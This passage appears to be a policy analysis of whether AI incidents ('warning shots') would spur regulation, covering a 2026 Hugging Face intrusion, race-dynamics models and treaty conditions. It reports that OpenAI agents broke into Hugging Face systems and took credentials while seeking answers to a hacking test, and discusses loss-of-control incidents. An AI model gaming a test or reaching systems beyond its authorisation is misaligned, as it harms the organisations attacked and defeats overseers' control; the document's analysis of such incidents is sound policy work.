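People would feel the effects of a cyberattack on essential services directly, as they did when they queued for fuel after the Colonial Pipeline attack. AI's role might also be easy to prove, because AI agents work faster than people can. The main risk, according to the essay, is that companies and officials would conclude that they needed more AI for defence. If a hostile state were responsible, the public would probably be angry with that state instead of the technology. The essay concludes that perhaps no warning will produce an adequate response, so advocates should not wait for one.

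### Scoring the July intrusion

The table applies the eight criteria to the Hugging Face intrusion, using what was known in early December 2026.

| Criterion | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | It happened | Pass |
| Timely | Hugging Face stopped the agents, and nobody has reported lasting harm | Probably a pass |
| Visceral | The public lost no service and saw no damage | Fail |
| Sudden | The news broke in one week, but its scale emerged over two months | Uncertain |
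| Unexpected | Researchers had predicted it, but it surprised OpenAI | Uncertain |
| Attribution | OpenAI confirmed within days that its models were responsible | Pass, though people dispute what it means |
| Backlash | Calls for a halt and calls for more AI in defence | Uncertain |
| Response availability | Several bills existed, but officials were still trying voluntary measures | Partial |

The intrusion did little to frighten the public. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no tampering with its public models. Fortune (2026) quotes an employee who helped write the technical report as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was looking for the answers to a hacking test.

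The incident meets the attribution criterion because no one disputes that AI agents carried out the attack. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". In a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Khlaaf wrote that the system had a faulty reward function and was doing a task people had given it. On this reading, the remedy is better test design, whereas someone who fears superintelligence sees a system that would do whatever its goal required. The criteria don't capture this disagreement because they require only that people blame AI.

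Both companies reacted much as the essay predicts in its discussion of backlash. OpenAI argued that capable models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, and Hugging Face's chief executive called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Others, including Senator Sanders and the dozens of public interest groups that asked Congress to investigate, wanted restraint. Several senators worried more about China.

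Congress had proposals to choose from, including the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act, an AI oversight bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). Even OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). But according to the essay, easier policies must also have failed first, and the White House signed its voluntary accord with the companies only in September. If the companies miss the accord's deadlines, the case for a law will be stronger.

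### An audience that already understands

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* in May 2025 that an event cannot by itself teach people what it means. In her view, a warning works if people already know that such evidence would show AI to be dangerous, can recognise it quickly, and can see from it something to do next.

Elmore imagines an AI that runs intensive care equipment and decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest, and some start a debate about end-of-life care. Elmore thinks campaigners should teach people in general terms why AI is dangerous, because nobody can predict which scenario will occur. Elmore also finds it callous to hope for a disaster.

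Elmore's model case is ChatGPT. Elmore knew the linguistic debate about whether computers could ever hold a conversation, and seeing one do so led Elmore to leave a job and start PauseAI US within months. Elmore adds that ChatGPT worked as a warning for others too, because almost everyone had assumed that computers could not talk like that. But if that assumption counts as preparation, nearly everyone is prepared for nearly anything, and the theory rules out very little. A fair test would measure what people believed before the event.

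Comparing three sets of resignations comes closer to such a test. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 and warned of the technology's dangers, and two leaders of OpenAI's safety work left the company in 2024. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his warning drew far more attention. Fortune (2026) suggests that Hinton had no public backlash to build on because data centres were not yet a political issue. This supports Elmore, though the Hugging Face intrusion also came only weeks before Coxon resigned.

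Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, think a clear warning would probably draw attention to the wrong danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could blame its weakness. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a bioweapon, for example, its developer could argue that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

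Yudkowsky and Soares cite Covid-19 as a warning that governments wasted, because dangerous research on viruses was still continuing almost everywhere in August 2025. The American funding ban of July 2026 weakens that example, although it came more than six years after the pandemic began. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that officials who already wanted to invade Iraq used the attacks of September 2001 to justify the invasion. Evidently, a small group of prepared officials can be enough to turn an event into government action, even if the event has little to do with their plan.

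Three Mile Island supports Elmore's argument about preparing the public, because organised critics and a recent film had led people to see a small release of radiation as a serious warning. Hiroshima is evidence against it, because Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year even though the public had not been prepared. However, the meaning of Hiroshima was obvious, and the scientists who lobbied Congress had understood the danger for years. The public may need less preparation when an event is unmistakable, but no AI incident so far has been.

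### Five conditions for a treaty

The newsletter The Option Space asked a narrower question, when a warning leads to an international agreement. It compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19 and found five conditions that help:

- An existing institution has the technical knowledge and the diplomatic standing to call governments together and draft a text.
- The evidence of what caused the harm is clear.
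- The harm crosses borders, so several countries have a stake.
- The main governments' interests point the same way.
- Someone has a ready technical or legal solution.

AI meets few of these conditions. No international body has the role for AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had after Chernobyl. Attribution is also harder, because a failure might result from the model, the company that deployed it or someone who misused it. The Option Space therefore predicts narrow agreements after particular incidents, and suggests using each small incident to build institutions and draft rules that could take effect in a larger crisis. The American–Chinese agreement to set up an alert channel fits this prediction.

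The four cases cannot test the conditions, because The Option Space derived the conditions from them. SARS is a better test, since the newsletter mentions it only briefly. It fits the conditions, because an institution and a draft were ready, the disease had crossed borders, and binding rules followed. The Montreal Protocol counts against the condition of clear evidence, because governments signed it before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole. Having institutions and draft controls ready seems to have mattered more than certainty about the cause.

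### Acting without a disaster

David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, thinks the debate uses the wrong comparisons. Before most disasters, politicians could wait because their own lives were not at stake, and some may have preferred to let public anger force them to act. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and a smaller one might not come first. Krueger expects leaders who realise this to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power.

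Krueger thinks people are inattentive or misinformed about the danger rather than indifferent to it, so open letters and incidents as limited as the Hugging Face intrusion can help. Krueger also thinks job losses might turn people against AI, and has noticed concern growing much faster since the start of 2026. An objection is that leaders have to believe the danger is real, and arguments alone seldom convince people of something so unfamiliar. One reader suggested using vivid fictional scenarios as a substitute for a real disaster. Reagan's reaction to *WarGames* is a small precedent for this.

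Krueger's main historical example is the atomic bomb, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. The MAUD report of 1941 supports this, since it helped persuade Roosevelt to act on calculations alone. But he responded by building the weapon. Krueger also notes that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. The failure of the Baruch Plan is better evidence against Krueger's view. The two governments disagreed about who would give up power first, and knowing that a nuclear war could kill them did not settle the disagreement. Leaders who feel personally threatened by a technology may also want to own it before anyone else does.

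### A model of the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out this problem mathematically. Two rivals are racing to deploy an AI that can do everything people can do, but faster. The result depends on five quantities:

- *V* is the value of the system if it is safe.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the side that comes second. In a race where the winner takes everything, it is zero.
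- *p* is the probability that the system is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the damage that each side suffers if it is not safe.
- *I* is the cost of deployment.

The side that deploys first can expect (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and the side that deploys second can expect *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*. A side deploys as soon as it expects more from going first than from going second. The difference between the two expected values is (1 − 2*S*)*pV* − *I*. The damage term, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both expressions and cancels, so the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision.

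Suppose *V* is 30, *p* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and the winner takes everything. A warning then convinces both sides that each would lose 100 in a disaster instead of 60.

| Expected payoff to one side | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | 2 | −6 |
| Its rival deploys first | −12 | −20 |
| Gain from going first | 14 | 14 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Before the warning, deployment was worth the risk. After it, deployment leaves even the winner worse off, but going first is still better than coming second by as much as before. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region", and it covers a wider range of values of *V* as the expected disaster grows. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that holds back can expect to survive if its threat of retaliation deters the other. The damage then counts only against attacking, so a larger expected disaster discourages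 attacking.

A warning can speed up the race if each side thinks its system is safer than its rival's. Suppose one side believes its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent. For that side, going first also lowers the risk of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × *D*. The gain from going first therefore rises from 17 before the warning to 19 after it. The people most worried about AI then have the strongest reason to hurry, and some founders of AI companies have given this kind of reason for entering the race.

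Tan considers three ways to change the result, and concludes that a warning will work only if it is severe enough to make governments adopt measures like these:

- Liability: a company deposits money before deployment and loses it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the side that goes first pays, so this cost does not cancel. By Tan's formula, a deposit above 70 would make waiting the better choice in the example. Making the company weigh the damage to both sides would take a deposit of twice *D*, which nobody could pay if *D* were the end of civilisation, though smaller deposits still help.
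- Sharing the prize: if the side that came second received about 30 per cent of the value, the gain from going first would disappear. With an equal split there would be no reason to race at all.
- Verification: if each side can check that its rival is years away, both can take their time. Near the finish, the same information could make the side that is behind deploy an unsafe system in desperation, so Tan would combine verification with a shared prize.

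### Testing the model's assumptions

Tan's comparison assumes that someone will go first, so it omits the table's last row, where neither side deploys. Before the warning, a side that trusted its rival to wait would have deployed anyway. After the warning, it would prefer to wait too, since zero is better than −6. The warning therefore removes greed as a motive for racing and leaves only fear of the rival, which verification and a treaty can address. In 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation similarly found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their result applies before a race begins, whereas in this race each side already expects the other to accelerate.

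The cancellation also depends on which belief the warning changes. Tan assumes that it raises *D*, but an accident might instead convince both sides that *p* is lower than they thought. In the example, going first is no longer worthwhile once *p* falls below one in three. A warning that AI systems do not work as their makers intend could therefore slow a race even if a warning about the scale of the disaster did not.

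The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. The United States built the atomic bomb first, but its monopoly lasted only four years and it did not dominate the Soviet Union. If the side that comes second in AI can catch up, *S* is well above zero and the pressure to hurry is much weaker. A government can impose liability on its own companies, but no one can make the United States or China pay a deposit, so this remedy helps more in a race between companies than in one between states.

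Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 fits the model, since supporters of the weapon argued that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. The test ban treaty of 1963 does not fit, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons testing within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both. Tan could answer that neither country expected to win everything and that both kept testing underground. Neither case tests the model well, because both sides could retaliate, and no past race has had all the features the model assumes.

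### Preparing a response in advance

Nearly all these writers want governments and campaigners to prepare before the next incident, though for different things. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally, and to use it later for a coordinated halt. This is the most ambitious of the proposals and would need the cooperation between rivals that the Baruch Plan never achieved.

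*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers steps that an organisation could take without a treaty. The organisation would check whether it is using an AI system in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure, and whether one failure there could cause others. It would also limit what the system can access and what it is authorised to do.

A government response also depends on officials hearing about the incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the European Union's AI Act and California's law mostly require companies to report only after harm is confirmed. They propose immediate alerts for some events, such as a developer losing control of a system or a thief copying a model. International health rules already require an alert for a single case of smallpox. When the researchers tested their criteria on ten incidents, five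 qualified for international coordination. A case in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy qualified only for a lower-level alert, so even rules that experts designed for this purpose may not treat such an event as an emergency.

Some AI governance researchers want advocates to prepare for the first days after an incident by deciding beforehand who will explain it to the public, who will brief officials and which policy to request. They also suggest asking politicians to agree in advance which events would justify which actions, so that the events are harder to explain away afterwards. Advocates who call every incident a warning may lose credibility before a serious one occurs. Some therefore want to hold back their boldest proposals until a policy window opens, while Elmore thinks patient persuasion has to come first.

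In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. By September 2026 Congress had done little to follow up, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.
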